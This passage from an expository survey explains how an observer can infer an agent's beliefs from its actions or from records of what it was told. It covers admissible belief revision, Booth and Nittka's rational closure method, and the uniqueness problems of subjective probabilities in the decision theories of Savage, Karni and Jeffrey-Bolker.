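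The result fails if some plans are incomparable. A drinks machine illustrates Lang's abstract counterexample. Its left button gives tea, its right button gives coffee, and a key swaps the two. Suppose an agent avoids superfluous steps but otherwise has no preference between plans, and the observer sees it press the swap key. It may want coffee and be about to press left, or want tea and be about to press right. Neither plan contains a superfluous step, since dropping the swap would produce the wrong drink. But the agent can't be indifferent between the drinks, because the swap would then be superfluous.

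The proof also relies on the agent knowing its surroundings. An agent unsure where it is may have a plan that reaches one goal in some worlds and the other goal in the rest. That plan guarantees the union without guaranteeing either goal, so the step from "reaches the union" to "reaches one of the two" fails.

### Keeping beliefs stable

The most general belief explains behaviour at one moment. Brafman and Tennenholtz make an assumption about how beliefs change, which they call admissibility. If the agent's new information allows at least one of its believed worlds, the agent must keep every believed world that the information allows and add no others.

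If local state *l*′ follows *l*, the requirement is:

*B*(*l*′) = next(*B*(*l*)) ∩ *PW*(*l*′), whenever this is not empty.

Here, next(*B*(*l*)) contains the worlds that the believed worlds become after the agent acts, and *PW*(*l*′) contains the worlds consistent with the new local state.

For example, suppose the robot believes the can is at A or B, and it sees that A is empty. It must now believe the can is at B. It may not start to consider C, and it could not have dropped A without learning something. This is close to conditioning in probability theory, where new evidence removes some possibilities and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

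If the robot finds that A and B are both empty, it has ruled out every world in its belief set. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this a revision state, in which the new belief set can be any non-empty set of worlds that the robot can't rule out. With only three places, it has to believe the can is at C. If there were also a place D, it could believe {C}, {D} or {C, D}, all of which would be admissible.

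A ranking of the possible initial worlds from most to least plausible can also describe admissible beliefs. At each local state, the agent believes the most plausible of the worlds it can't rule out. Suppose a robot believes {A, B}, then C if both are empty, and then D. It ranks A and B together at the top, C below them and D last. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove in their first theorem that, for agents with perfect recall, a belief assignment is admissible exactly when some such ranking generates it.

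Perfect recall means that the agent's local state contains all its earlier local states. Without it, the two descriptions can give different beliefs. Suppose the robot believes {A, B}, checks A, finds nothing, and then loses all record of the visit, so its state no longer rules out A. A fixed ranking would return A to the robot's beliefs because A is as plausible as B, while admissibility would keep A out because the robot had already dropped it.

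### Plans that remain best

Brafman and Tennenholtz give several reasons for modelling agents with admissible beliefs. Most of these reasons depend on a further assumption, the sure-thing principle. If one action's perceived outcome is at least as good as another's over each of two lists of worlds, the principle requires it to be at least as good over the two lists joined end to end.

They also express this using the union of two belief sets, but a union differs from a joined list when the sets overlap. Averaging satisfies the principle for joined lists, which count a shared world twice, but can fail it for unions, which count that world once, as in the umbrella example. So an agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle without having a most general belief.

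According to their second theorem, if an agent's beliefs are admissible, a plan that is most preferred at the start remains most preferred at every later state, so the agent has no reason to change it. Without admissibility, the agent might change plans. For example, a woman could be sure of rain at breakfast and plan to take her umbrella, then become sure of sun at the door without learning anything new, and leave the umbrella behind.

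Brafman and Tennenholtz count a plan as "most preferred" even if others are equally good, and the theorem has exceptions when there are such ties. Suppose a woman who uses maximin is about to hear on the radio whether it will snow. If it won't, there will be sun or rain, with the usual umbrella values. If it will, she gets 0 whatever she does. She considers all three possible and plans to leave the umbrella at home if there is no snow. At the start, every plan has a worst case of 0, so hers is as good as any. But if she hears that it won't snow, her belief set becomes {sun, rain}, and taking the umbrella, with a worst case of 2, beats leaving it, with a worst case of 1. The theorem does hold for a plan that was strictly better than all the others at the start. If ties are allowed, it also doesn't cover revision states, because foolish actions in situations the agent thinks won't arise don't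 make a plan look worse at the start.

The result in the other direction is more robust. If an agent's beliefs are admissible, a plan it builds by backwards induction is also most preferred at the start. In backwards induction, the agent chooses the best action at each of its last decisions, then at the decisions before those, and so on back to the beginning.

These results help an observer who doesn't know how the agent updates its beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that an observer can model any agent as having admissible beliefs if it acts consistently with backwards induction and satisfies the sure-thing principle, even if its real beliefs are not admissible. They also state that an observer can attribute admissible beliefs at every state if some attributed beliefs explain the agent's policy at its initial state and at later revision states, so they call admissibility "almost free".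 The radio example shows that this attribution needs the same care with ties.

A further theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the observer can explain each action by its immediate results instead of comparing complete plans. To do this, the observer attributes admissible beliefs along with a new utility function over individual states.

This convenience has a drawback, because new utilities can replace a plausibility ranking, as in the example of the woman who enjoys rain. Brafman and Tennenholtz give a general method for making this replacement for a maximin agent that makes a single choice. Suppose the original utilities are positive and at most *n*. For each world of rank *m*, with rank 1 the most plausible, the observer adds *m* × *n* to the utility of every action in that world. Utilities in the less plausible worlds are then too high to be the worst case, so the new agent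 ignores those worlds as the old one did, but without considering them less plausible.

### Finding the most general admissible beliefs

Brafman and Tennenholtz combine the two preferences in an algorithm that finds the most general admissible belief assignment, if there is one. The algorithm needs a separate method for finding the most general belief at a single local state.

For a single choice under maximin, that method can start with every possible world. If some rival action has a better worst case than the chosen one, the method removes the worlds where the chosen action does worst, then checks again. The removed worlds can't be part of any explanation, because the rival would still have a better worst case in any belief set that was drawn from the worlds before the removal and included one of them. When Alex leaves the chocolate, for example, this removes Switzerland and keeps the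 other five countries.

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with every world that is possible at the initial local state.
2. If no worlds remain, stop, because no admissible assignment exists.
3. Reduce the set to its largest subset that explains the agent's policy at the initial state.
4. Follow the agent through the later local states that this set allows. At each one, keep the worlds that the agent's information has not ruled out.
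5. If the resulting belief fails to explain what the agent does at some later state, find the largest part of it that does. Remove the other worlds from the initial set and go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, accept these beliefs. The local states that remain are ones where every believed world has been refuted, so repeat the procedure from each of them.

In the radio example, the observer starts with sun, rain and snow. Since every plan has the same worst case, step 3 keeps all three. If the radio rules out snow, step 4 gives {sun, rain}. In step 5, the observer finds that this set does not explain why the woman leaves the umbrella, though {sun} does. The observer therefore removes rain and starts again with {sun, snow}, which passes every test. The observer concludes that the woman initially takes sun and snow seriously and considers rain less plausible than either.

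If the decision criterion has the union property, this procedure can't miss a weaker explanation. When two initial belief sets each explain the agent's behaviour at the start and at every later state they reach, their union does too. At each such state, the worlds that survive from the union are those that survive from either set. If worlds survive from both, the union property applies, and if they survive from only one, that set already explains the behaviour. By the earlier argument, there is therefore a largest initial belief set that explains the behaviour.

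Brafman and Tennenholtz bound the algorithm's running time by *O*(*i*² · *m* · *c*). Here *i* is the number of possible initial worlds, *m* is the number of local states the agent can meet while following its policy, and *c* is the time needed to find a most general belief at one local state. Each return to step 2 removes at least one world, so there are at most *i* passes from each starting point, and there are at most *i* starting points. Each pass checks up to *m* states, and each check takes time *c*. The total is manageable when *c* is small, but *c* could be very large if the observer has to try every subset of worlds.

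### What the weakest belief leaves out

There is a good argument that the most general belief rarely attributes too much. If the agent's real belief set is among the candidates, the most general belief contains it, so anything true in every world of the most general belief is also true in every world of the real one. The agent therefore believes everything the rule attributes to it. Where a most general belief exists, the rule also matches McCarthy's suggestion of attributing only what all the good assignments share.

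This guarantee depends on the observer having the right utilities and decision criterion, and it applies only to the beliefs the rule attributes. When the woman takes her umbrella under maximin, the most general belief is the set of all three kinds of weather. The observer can safely conclude that her choice doesn't show whether she expects rain, but not that she has no opinion.

Someone who uses the attribution to predict her behaviour draws the second conclusion. If a raincoat were available, she would switch to it if she had no opinion about rain, but not if she were sure of it. The rule therefore yields a definite prediction about whether she would switch, even though the evidence doesn't settle this.

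At other times, an observer can predict nothing from a weak belief. Before the radio report, a woman who treats snow as a real possibility faces the same worst case under every plan, so an observer who assumes she follows maximin has no reason to expect one plan rather than another. The more worlds a belief set contains, the more easily one disastrous world can make every plan's worst case the same.

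People don't seem to look for the weakest or safest belief when they explain each other's behaviour. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for keys that open the way to a treasure chest. For each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The experimenters compared the rankings with a computer model's predictions.

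A statement's probability given the player's actions predicted the rankings poorly, with a correlation of 0.36. Combining this with informativity, which is how much a listener would learn from the statement if they could see the scene but had learned nothing from the player's actions, raised the correlation to 0.68. Causal relevance alone reached 0.81. It measures, roughly, whether the player would have acted differently without the belief and the same way with it. If a player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" is a better explanation than "she believes box 2 is empty", even if the second is almost certainly true.

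The figure for accuracy is low partly because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, which left accuracy little room to affect the rankings. They also asked what people would naturally say, not which attribution was true or best predicted the player's next move. Still, the results suggest that a rule that keeps only the safest beliefs will often leave out the one people would give as the explanation.

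### What a successful admissible model shows

Admissibility helps an observer predict behaviour only until the agent turns out to be completely wrong. At a revision state, it allows any belief about the remaining worlds, so the observer must wait for the agent's next action or make another assumption, such as that the agent holds the most general belief. If A and B are empty and C and D remain, the observer would then predict the behaviour of a robot that considers both C and D possible. The observer falls back on this assumption for lack of evidence, since nothing the robot has done so far supports {C, D} over {C}.

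Requiring beliefs to be admissible rules out very little, so a model that successfully explains an agent's behavior with admissible beliefs is also poor evidence about how the agent really changes its mind. A robot's designer might work out a sensible plan in advance and store it as a table of observations and moves. The robot would look up each move and never update a belief, yet an observer may be able to explain all its moves with admissible beliefs. The same model would fit equally well a second robot that made the same moves by updating a ranking of worlds exactly as the model describes.

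Admissibility excludes at least some behaviour. Suppose a woman picks up her umbrella, learns nothing new, and puts it back. This takes effort and gets her nothing she wants. If her desires stay fixed, no initial belief would make that whole sequence her best plan. The observer therefore can't attribute admissible beliefs to her, and has to consider whether she changed her mind without new evidence, changed what she wanted, or simply made a mistake.

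Even that test needs more evidence than most observers have. The theorem concerns a full policy, but an observer who watches the robot find the can at A doesn't learn what it would have done if A had been empty. To find out how an agent revises its beliefs, the observer would have to give it several different sequences of information, including some that refute everything it believed, or examine its internal workings.

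## Inferring beliefs from what an agent was told and accepted

An observer can also infer someone's beliefs from a record of a conversation, rather than from her actions. The record lists what she hears, in order, and some of what she believes after each message. Booth and Nittka, in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations*, ask what an observer can infer from such a record about her beliefs before the first message, the beliefs she didn't mention, and her beliefs after the next message. They have in mind computers that track a user's beliefs during a dialogue, and court cases where guilt depends on who knew what, and when.

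The method assumes that the agent's statements are sincere, so the observer doesn't need to know what she wants, but the method would fail for Parikh's Muscovite. The observer must also assume a particular way in which the agent changes her beliefs. Booth and Nittka pick one and say that others deserve study too.

### Past messages and core beliefs

In their model, a mental state has two parts. One is a sequence of sentences, which records the messages the agent has received so far. The other is a core belief, a sentence that the agent never gives up whatever it hears. Each new message goes at the end of the sequence. To work out its current beliefs, the agent starts with the core and goes back through the sequence from the newest sentence to the oldest. It adds each sentence that is consistent with everything collected so far and skips the rest. If β₁ is the core, β₂ the newest message and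 βₖ the oldest, the result is:

*f*(β₁) = β₁

*f*(βₖ, …, β₁) = βₖ ∧ *f*(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁) if that is consistent, and otherwise *f*(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁).

The agent believes whatever follows from the result. Suppose Maria has the core belief that the library is closed, and hears three messages:

| Message | What Maria then believes |
|---|---|
| None yet | The library is closed |
| "Today is a holiday" | The library is closed and today is a holiday |
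| "If today is a holiday, the library is open" | The library is closed and today is not a holiday |
| "The library is open" | No change |

Maria accepts the conditional because it is consistent with her core. The conditional and her core together imply that today is not a holiday, so she skips the older message about the holiday. She rejects the last message because it contradicts her core. The logic of this example comes from Nittka and Booth's *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations* (2008). They concede that treating newer messages as more reliable is "highly debatable".

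An agent of this kind accepts any message that is consistent with its core. It keeps believing that message when the next one arrives, unless the two conflict given the core. After each message, it believes either the message or its negation, so the model cannot represent someone who hears that the library is open and suspends judgement.

### Too many explanations

A mental state explains the record if the calculated beliefs include everything the observer recorded after each message. Some state always does, because the core can be a contradiction, such as "the library is open and not open". Everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would believe every sentence in the record and its negation at every step. This explanation fits any record, so we learn nothing about the agent from it.

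If a record of what an agent was told and then believed has one explanation, it has infinitely many. Suppose Maria hears that the library is open and then believes that the café is open. She may have thought all along that the café opens whenever the library does, or she may already have believed that the café was open. Her core belief may also be that the library is closed, in which case she ignored the message and her view of the café does not depend on it.

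Booth and Nittka look for the explanation that makes only the necessary assumptions about what the agent believes. They first find the best sequence for a given core, then the best core.

### The best sequence for a given core

In this model, a series of messages affects the agent's beliefs in the same way as a single message that combines them, which is *f* applied to the messages and the core. The observer can therefore rewrite each entry in the record as a conditional belief that the agent held at the start, of the form "if it learned X, it would believe Y". The record contains a few such conditionals, and the observer has to fill in the rest.

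Booth and Nittka do this with rational closure, a construction that Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published in 1992. It sorts conditionals into levels. A textbook example has three conditionals: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. Read as strict if-then statements about some animal, they together imply that it is not a penguin. The two conditionals about penguins are therefore "exceptional" and move to the next level without the one about birds. Those two alone are compatible with the animal being a penguin, so the sorting stops.

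The levels then become a sequence of sentences. An agent that hears "this is a penguin" first tries to add all three statements, but they are inconsistent with the message. It then tries the two about penguins, which are consistent with it, and concludes that the animal doesn't fly. In terms of possible worlds, rational closure gives every world the highest plausibility the conditionals allow.

Booth and Nittka work through a record that we can restate using the library. Maria hears "the library is open" (*p*) and then believes that the café is open (*r*). Next she hears "today is a holiday" (*q*) and then believes that the library is closed (¬*p*). The observer tries ¬*p* as Maria's core.

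1. Combine the messages with the core. The first message contradicts the core, so only ¬*p* remains. The holiday message is consistent with it, which gives *q* ∧ ¬*p*.
2. Write down the conditionals. On learning ¬*p* she would believe *r*, and on learning *q* ∧ ¬*p* she would believe ¬*p*.
3. Look for exceptional conditionals. As an if-then statement, the one about the holiday is trivially true, and the other is ¬*p* → *r*. Together they don't rule out a closed library, on a holiday or otherwise. Neither is exceptional, so the next level is empty.
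4. Turn the levels into a sequence: (⊤, ¬*p* → *r*). The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, and it comes from the empty level.
5. Calculate the beliefs. At the start, and again after the first message, Maria believes that the library is closed and the café is open. After the second message she also believes that today is a holiday.

This matches the record. The result also makes sense, because if Maria rejected the first message, she can't have learned from it that the café was open, and must have believed that already.

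Booth and Nittka prove that a core is acceptable, meaning that some sequence explains the record with it, exactly when the construction puts an always-true sentence (⊤) at the front of the sequence it builds.

They then compare sequences by their belief traces, which list what the agent believes at the start and after each message. The observer prefers the sequence with weaker beliefs at the first point where the two traces are not equivalent. They prove that the rational closure sequence does at least as well in this comparison as any other that explains the record with the same core (Proposition 3.5). If another sequence does equally well, rational closure never predicts more beliefs than that sequence does after a further message (Proposition 3.6).

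Such ties do occur. Booth and Nittka give an example in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* that we can adapt to Maria's first exchange, in which she hears that the library is open and believes that the café is too. Suppose she started with the conditional "if the library is open, so is the café", and the core is empty. She might also have an older sentence, "the library is open, the café is closed and it is raining". While she accepts the conditional, she skips the older sentence, so it doesn't affect her belief trace. But if she now hears that the library is open and the café is closed, she drops the conditional and comes to believe that it is raining. Rational closure leaves the older sentence out because nothing in the record supports it.

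An explanation that attributes the fewest beliefs at the start can attribute more beliefs later than a rival explanation does. Suppose that after this exchange Maria hears that it is raining, and the observer doesn't record what she then believes. Under rational closure, she starts with "if the library is open, so is the café" and ends up believing that the library is open, the café is open and it is raining. She could instead have started with "if the library is open, the café is open and it is dry". News of the rain would make her drop that whole conditional, leaving her with no opinion about the café. This second explanation attributes more to her at the start and less at the end. Booth and Nittka's ordering ranks it lower because initial beliefs are compared first, but an observer interested mainly in her final beliefs might reasonably prefer a different ordering.

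A rule that minimised change would also give different answers. If Maria hears and accepts three unrelated statements, Booth and Nittka's method gives her no initial beliefs and adds the statements one at a time. They contrast this with Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang's belief extrapolation, a method for working out how the world developed from scattered reports. Belief extrapolation minimises change, so its result for the same three statements is that all of them were true throughout. In this example, assuming as little as possible conflicts with keeping things stable, although the two fit together well in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model.

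### The weakest acceptable core

Booth and Nittka choose the weakest acceptable core. Their Proposition 4.1 shows that if two cores are acceptable, so is their disjunction. A weakest acceptable core therefore exists for the same reason that a most general belief exists under maximin. Booth and Nittka call this core, together with its rational closure sequence, the rational explanation.

To find it, their algorithm starts with an empty core, ⊤, and builds the rational closure sequence. If the sentence at the front is not always true, the algorithm adds it to the core and starts again. For Maria's record, the empty core gives two conditionals. If she learned that the library is open, she would believe the café is open. If she learned that the library is open on a holiday, she would believe it is closed. Nobody can consistently satisfy the second conditional while accepting what she has learned,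 so it stays exceptional at every level. The algorithm therefore adds "if the library is open, today is not a holiday" to the core. On the next round nothing is exceptional, and the algorithm stops.

The new core is weaker than the one in the worked example, and it leads to different beliefs:

| | Core: the library is closed | Core: the library is closed on holidays |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The library is closed and the café is open | If the library is open, today is not a holiday and the café is open |
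| After "the library is open" | No change | The library is open, today is not a holiday and the café is open |
| After "today is a holiday" | The library is closed, the café is open and today is a holiday | The library is closed and today is a holiday |

With the weaker core, Maria believes the first message and changes her mind when she hears about the holiday. She ends with no opinion about the café, because her only reason for thinking it open was that the library was. The observer could decide between the two cores by telling her that the library is open and today is not a holiday. She would accept this with the weaker core and reject it with the stronger one.

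The algorithm always finishes, but it can be slow. Booth and Nittka point out that if someone hears a series of unrelated statements and ends up denying all of them, the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of statements.

The weakest core is economical, and it can only get stronger when the observer adds earlier or later exchanges to the record, so nothing in it ever has to be withdrawn. Booth and Nittka prove that, up to logical equivalence, choosing the weakest core is the only rule that has this property, always returns an acceptable core, and returns a consistent one whenever one exists. The result holds even if the property is required only for later exchanges, or only for earlier ones.

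### One unseen message

That result covers exchanges before or after the record, but not exchanges missing from within it. Suppose Maria hears that the library is open and believes it, then hears that today is a holiday and believes that the library is closed. If she received no other messages, her core must include "if today is a holiday, the library is closed", because nothing else in the model could make her drop a belief she had just accepted.

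Suppose that between the two messages someone told her that the library was closed, and she believed it. That message explains her final belief without reference to the holiday, so the weakest core is empty. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If Maria next hears that today is a holiday but the library is open, she will reject this if she has the core belief and accept it if she doesn't. Booth and Nittka acknowledge that assuming a complete record is "rather strong", since it means that the observer watched the agent the whole time.

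Nittka and Booth later relaxed the assumption. They put a placeholder in the record wherever a message may be missing, treat each placeholder as a new sentence about which nothing is known, run the same algorithm, and keep only the part of the core that doesn't involve placeholders. If messages could have gone missing anywhere, one placeholder between each pair of recorded messages is enough, because it can stand for everything relevant that the agent heard between them. If the observer knows where the gaps are, a single gap may need as many placeholders as there are recorded messages after it. The observer should allow for the largest possible number of missing messages, because each extra one can only weaken the core. In Maria's case, allowing for one missing message removes her core belief about holidays.

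Some records can be explained only if the agent heard something that was not recorded. Suppose Maria hears that the library is open and believes that the café is open, then hears the same thing again and believes that the café is closed. Repeating a message changes nothing in the model, so there is no consistent explanation if the record is complete. There is one if she also heard, between the two messages, that the café closes whenever the library is open.

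Placeholders can also stand for words the observer doesn't understand. Suppose someone hears *p* and expresses a belief in a language the observer doesn't know, then hears *q* and no longer holds that belief. The observer can still conclude that, after hearing *p*, the speaker believed *q* was false. If *q* had been compatible with her beliefs, she would have added it without giving any of them up.

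### Recording what the agent does not believe

That last inference uses a non-belief, something the observer knows the agent didn't believe at a certain point. People often reveal non-beliefs. If Maria hears that the library is open and asks whether the café is too, she presumably has no view about the café.

Booth and Nittka extended their method to such records in 2008. A contradictory core can't explain a non-belief, since an agent with that core believes everything. They exclude it even when the record contains no non-beliefs, because they think it better to admit having no explanation than to call the agent inconsistent. As a result, some records have no explanation, such as that of a person who hears a statement and believes neither it nor its negation. Another is that of a contrarian who hears *p* and believes not-*p*, then hears not-*p* and believes *p*. The earlier method gave the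 contrarian a contradictory core.

The construction must now also satisfy negative conditionals, which state what the agent would *not* believe on learning something. If combining the statements at some level with the new information would produce a belief that a negative conditional rules out, the method adds the negation of that information to the level. When the agent receives the information, it then skips that level and uses a weaker one. The weakest acceptable core and the results about the best sequence carry over, provided the record has an explanation.

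We can infer a lot from what an agent does not believe. In a version of one of Booth and Nittka's examples, Maria hears that the library is open and believes that the café is open. She then hears that there is a power cut, and no longer believes that the café is open. Finally, she hears that the street lights are on, and believes that there is no power cut. The rational explanation attributes to her the core belief that the street lights are never on during a power cut. It also implies that she believed there was no power cut after the first message, since otherwise hearing of one would not have made her give up any beliefs. At the end, she again believes that the café is open, because she no longer has a reason to doubt it.

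### Which conclusions are safe

Attributing a weak core to an agent treats her as credulous, because the fewer core beliefs she has, the more messages the observer expects her to accept. As with the most general belief, the observer can rely only on what the rule attributes. If Maria changes her beliefs as the model assumes, she will reject any message that contradicts the weakest core, but she may also reject some that the observer expects her to accept.

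Nittka and Booth give an example in which this goes badly wrong. Put in terms of the library, Maria already believes that the library is open. Someone tells her that it is closed, and the observer doesn't record her reaction. She then hears that the alarm is on exactly when the library is closed, and believes that either the alarm is on or the library is open. The weakest core is empty, so the observer concludes that she now thinks the library is closed and the alarm is on. But if her core belief was "the library is open", the observer is wrong on both counts, because she thinks that the library is open and the alarm is off.

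Several attributions can remain possible even when we know everything the agent believes after each message. If Maria accepts three unrelated statements in turn and believes nothing further, her core may be empty, or it may be the first statement. The two possibilities differ only in how she would react if someone denied that statement, and nobody has.

Nittka and Booth suggest checking each conclusion by adding its opposite to the record and running the algorithm again. For example, to check whether Maria accepted the message that the library is closed, the observer records "the library is closed" as a non-belief at that point. The altered record has an explanation, so the original record doesn't establish that she accepted the message. If the altered record had no explanation, every explanation of the original record would support the conclusion. Few conclusions pass this check, which applies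 McCarthy's suggestion of attributing only what all the good assignments agree on.

Observers can infer an agent's beliefs better when they have several copies of it. Nittka and Booth note in a shorter 2007 paper that the method can also be used to search for one initial state that explains several records, such as those of identical software agents that received different messages.

### Agents with limited time and memory

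This model unrealistically assumes that Maria remembers every message, notices every inconsistency and believes everything that follows from what she has collected. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, consider agents with limited computing resources and memory. Such an agent is not guaranteed to attribute the right beliefs to another, however long it reasons.

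Suppose Maria can hold only two sentences in memory, "the library is open" and "today is Monday", and she can infer from the first that the café is open. To store that conclusion, she must discard one of the two. An observer may know everything she has heard and every rule she reasons with, and still not know whether she believes that today is Monday. Waiting doesn't help, because with each new inference the observer again can't tell which sentence she discarded.

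As a remedy, Alechina and colleagues propose attributing a reasoning strategy to the other agent along with its beliefs. The strategy can be an order of preference among sentences. If an agent knows another agent's strategy, the beliefs it attributes to that agent become correct in the limit. But it has to learn the strategy first, and a record of messages and replies may fit several strategies, just as it can fit several cores.

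## How decision theory obtains unique degrees of belief

In the models described so far, belief is all or nothing, and an agent either takes a possible world seriously or disregards it. Decision theorists usually attribute degrees of belief instead, so someone can be 70% confident of rain. This gives the observer many more candidates, since there are infinitely many ways to divide 100% between even two possibilities. Using a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the observer can identify exactly one of them from the agent's preferences, but only by making an assumption about what the agent wants that the agent's choices can't fully test.

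### From preferences to probabilities

A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they match those of someone who follows a particular decision rule. In Savage's theorem, the rule is to maximise expected utility. Someone who follows it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and prefers the action with the highest total. Savage calls possible worlds "states" and treats an action as a list of the outcome it leads to in each state. His axioms require, among other things, that the agent can compare any two actions and that it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

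An observer can infer a woman's probabilities from her preferences by offering her bets. Suppose she can have either $100 if it rains or $100 if a roulette wheel with 100 equal slots stops on one of the first 30. If she picks the rain bet, she thinks rain is more than 30% likely. The observer then adds winning slots until she switches to the wheel, and uses a wheel with more slots to get a more exact figure. Savage's axioms replace the wheel by guaranteeing that the states can be divided as finely as necessary. Once the observer knows her probabilities, her choices between gambles reveal her utilities. If she is indifferent between a coffee and a 60% chance of lunch, the coffee is worth 60% as much to her as the lunch, assuming that getting nothing has a utility of zero.

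Savage claims that if the preferences satisfy all his axioms, exactly one probability function represents them together with some utility function over outcomes. The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so *u* can be replaced only by *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

The claim depends on the words "over outcomes". Each outcome gets a single utility, whatever the state, so $100 must be worth as much to the woman in the rain as in the sun. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this a convention, because the axioms don't imply it and no choice could refute it. The axioms do rule out some ways utility could depend on the state. For example, she can't prefer an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain but the ice cream to the umbrella in the sun. But they allow every difference between outcomes to matter four times as much to her when it rains.

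### A tie that choices can't break

Suppose an action has a utility of 10 in one state and 4 in another. Two attributions give it the same expected utility:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| First attribution: utility | 10 | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Second attribution: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Second attribution: utility | 6.25 | 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

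The second attribution multiplies every utility in state 1 by 0.625 and every utility in state 2 by 2.5. The match is not special to this action. If an action's original utilities are *x* and *y*, then:

0.8 × 0.625*x* + 0.2 × 2.5*y* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*.

The two attributions therefore predict the same choices among all such actions. The agent may think the states equally likely, or she may think state 1 four times as likely but care a quarter as much about what she gets in it.

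In Karni's general method, the observer chooses any positive, bounded function γ of the states, multiplies each state's probability by γ, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divides the utilities in each state by γ. In the table, γ is 1.6 for state 1 and 0.4 for state 2. With finitely many states, the observer can reach any probabilities that are zero for exactly the same states as the original ones.

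Even a probability of zero assigned by Savage's method can misrepresent what a person believes. For example, a gravely ill man may not care what happens to his money after he dies. He is then indifferent between any two bets that differ only in what they pay if he is dead, so the method gives his death a probability of zero.

Savage's convention breaks ties by selecting the attribution on which each outcome is worth the same in every state. But the attribution it selects depends on how the observer describes the outcomes, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example about dollars and yen. In a smaller version with made-up exchange rates, a trader is indifferent between winning $10 if one candidate is elected and winning $10 if the other is. A dollar will buy 100 yen if the first candidate wins and 150 yen if the second does. An observer who assumes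 that a dollar is worth the same to the trader either way concludes that the trader thinks the candidates are equally likely to win.

Another observer describes the same bets as ¥1,000 on the first candidate and ¥1,500 on the rival, and assumes that a yen is worth the same to the trader whichever candidate wins. Since she needs a larger prize to bet on the rival, this observer concludes that she gives the first candidate a 60% chance (0.6 × 1,000 = 0.4 × 1,500). Both observers have followed Savage's convention, but at most one of them can be right about what the trader values, and we can't tell which from her choices between these bets.

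### Attempts to restore uniqueness

One response is to accept that several probability distributions fit the agent's preferences and give a separate reason for choosing one. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler provide axioms for preferences with state-dependent utilities, but these don't determine a unique distribution. They then offer an economic motivation for selecting one as the agent's "subjective probabilities". Others can accept the axioms and still dispute that selection.

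Another response is to ask about situations in which the probabilities are known. Suppose the observer asks the agent in the table whether she would prefer $100 in state 1 or $100 in state 2 if the two states were equally likely. On the first attribution she would be indifferent, and on the second she would prefer the money in state 2, where money matters four times as much to her. But if she thinks the states are not equally likely, her answer describes a preference about an imaginary situation, and nobody can watch her act on it. Baccelli (2017) examines a strategy of this kind, which needs preferences that go beyond the agent's choices.

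Karni wants to identify degrees of belief from choices alone, and has a practical reason to care which probabilities are right. Policyholders can often influence the risks they insure against. If an insurer attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a client, it may predict her current choices correctly but mispredict what she will prefer after new information arrives. It could then offer a new policy that she would gladly accept but that gives her the wrong incentives.

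His theory therefore adds actions that can change the probabilities, and signals that the agent may receive before acting. In his example, someone learns their cholesterol level from a blood test, then chooses a diet, an exercise regimen and an insurance policy. The agent ranks complete plans, each of which specifies an action and a bet for every possible test result and for the case of no result.

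Actions help rule out reweighted attributions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of staying healthy if she rests and an 80% chance if she exercises. As before, the observer multiplies the probability of health by 1.6 and the probability of illness by 0.4. For resting, this gives 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1. For exercising, it gives 1.28 and 0.08, which add up to 1.36. To bring this total back to 1 without changing any predictions, the observer would have to make every outcome worth 36% more after exercise. The reweighted attribution therefore fails if we require that the value of money can depend on her health but not on whether she exercised.

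Karni looks for "constant utility bets", whose payoffs exactly compensate for the effects of good or bad health. Someone who holds such a bet is equally well off healthy or ill, so the only thing about exercise that matters to her is that it is tedious. A worrying blood test should then not change how strongly she prefers resting. Karni uses patterns like this to identify the bets from people's choices, and then uses the bets to identify a unique prior.

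This improves on Savage's convention, since the observer can look for constant utility bets in the agent's behaviour. It still assumes, as an axiom, that how strongly the agent prefers one payment to another, given her state of health, doesn't depend on the action or the signal. Someone who enjoys spending money on holidays more because she has been exercising would violate this axiom. The theory also requires the agent's preferences over a very large set of plans, which few observers will ever know.

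### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not separate states from outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they were true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The theory does not need Savage's assumption about outcomes, but the agent's preferences usually do not determine unique probabilities.

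For example, these two attributions rank every proposition about rain in the same way:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| First attribution: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First attribution: desirability | −1 | 1 |
| Second attribution: probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second attribution: desirability | −2 | 0.67 |

In both attributions, dry weather is good news, rain is bad news, and "it will rain or it won't" has a desirability of zero. To get the second attribution from the first, the observer multiplies each proposition's probability by 1 + *cV* and divides its desirability by the same factor, where *V* is the proposition's original desirability and *c* is 0.5. The ranking also stays the same with more propositions, provided that 1 + *cV* is positive for all of them.

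Given that proviso, the probabilities are unique if the agent's desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. If some propositions are bad without limit, any positive *c* makes 1 + *cV* negative for one of them, and if others are good without limit, any negative *c* does the same. That leaves only *c* = 0, which changes nothing. An observer can't establish from any finite record of preferences that the agent's desirabilities are unbounded. If there is a limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent, even a complete record of her preferences doesn't settle her probabilities uniquely.

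### Degrees of belief that aren't probabilities

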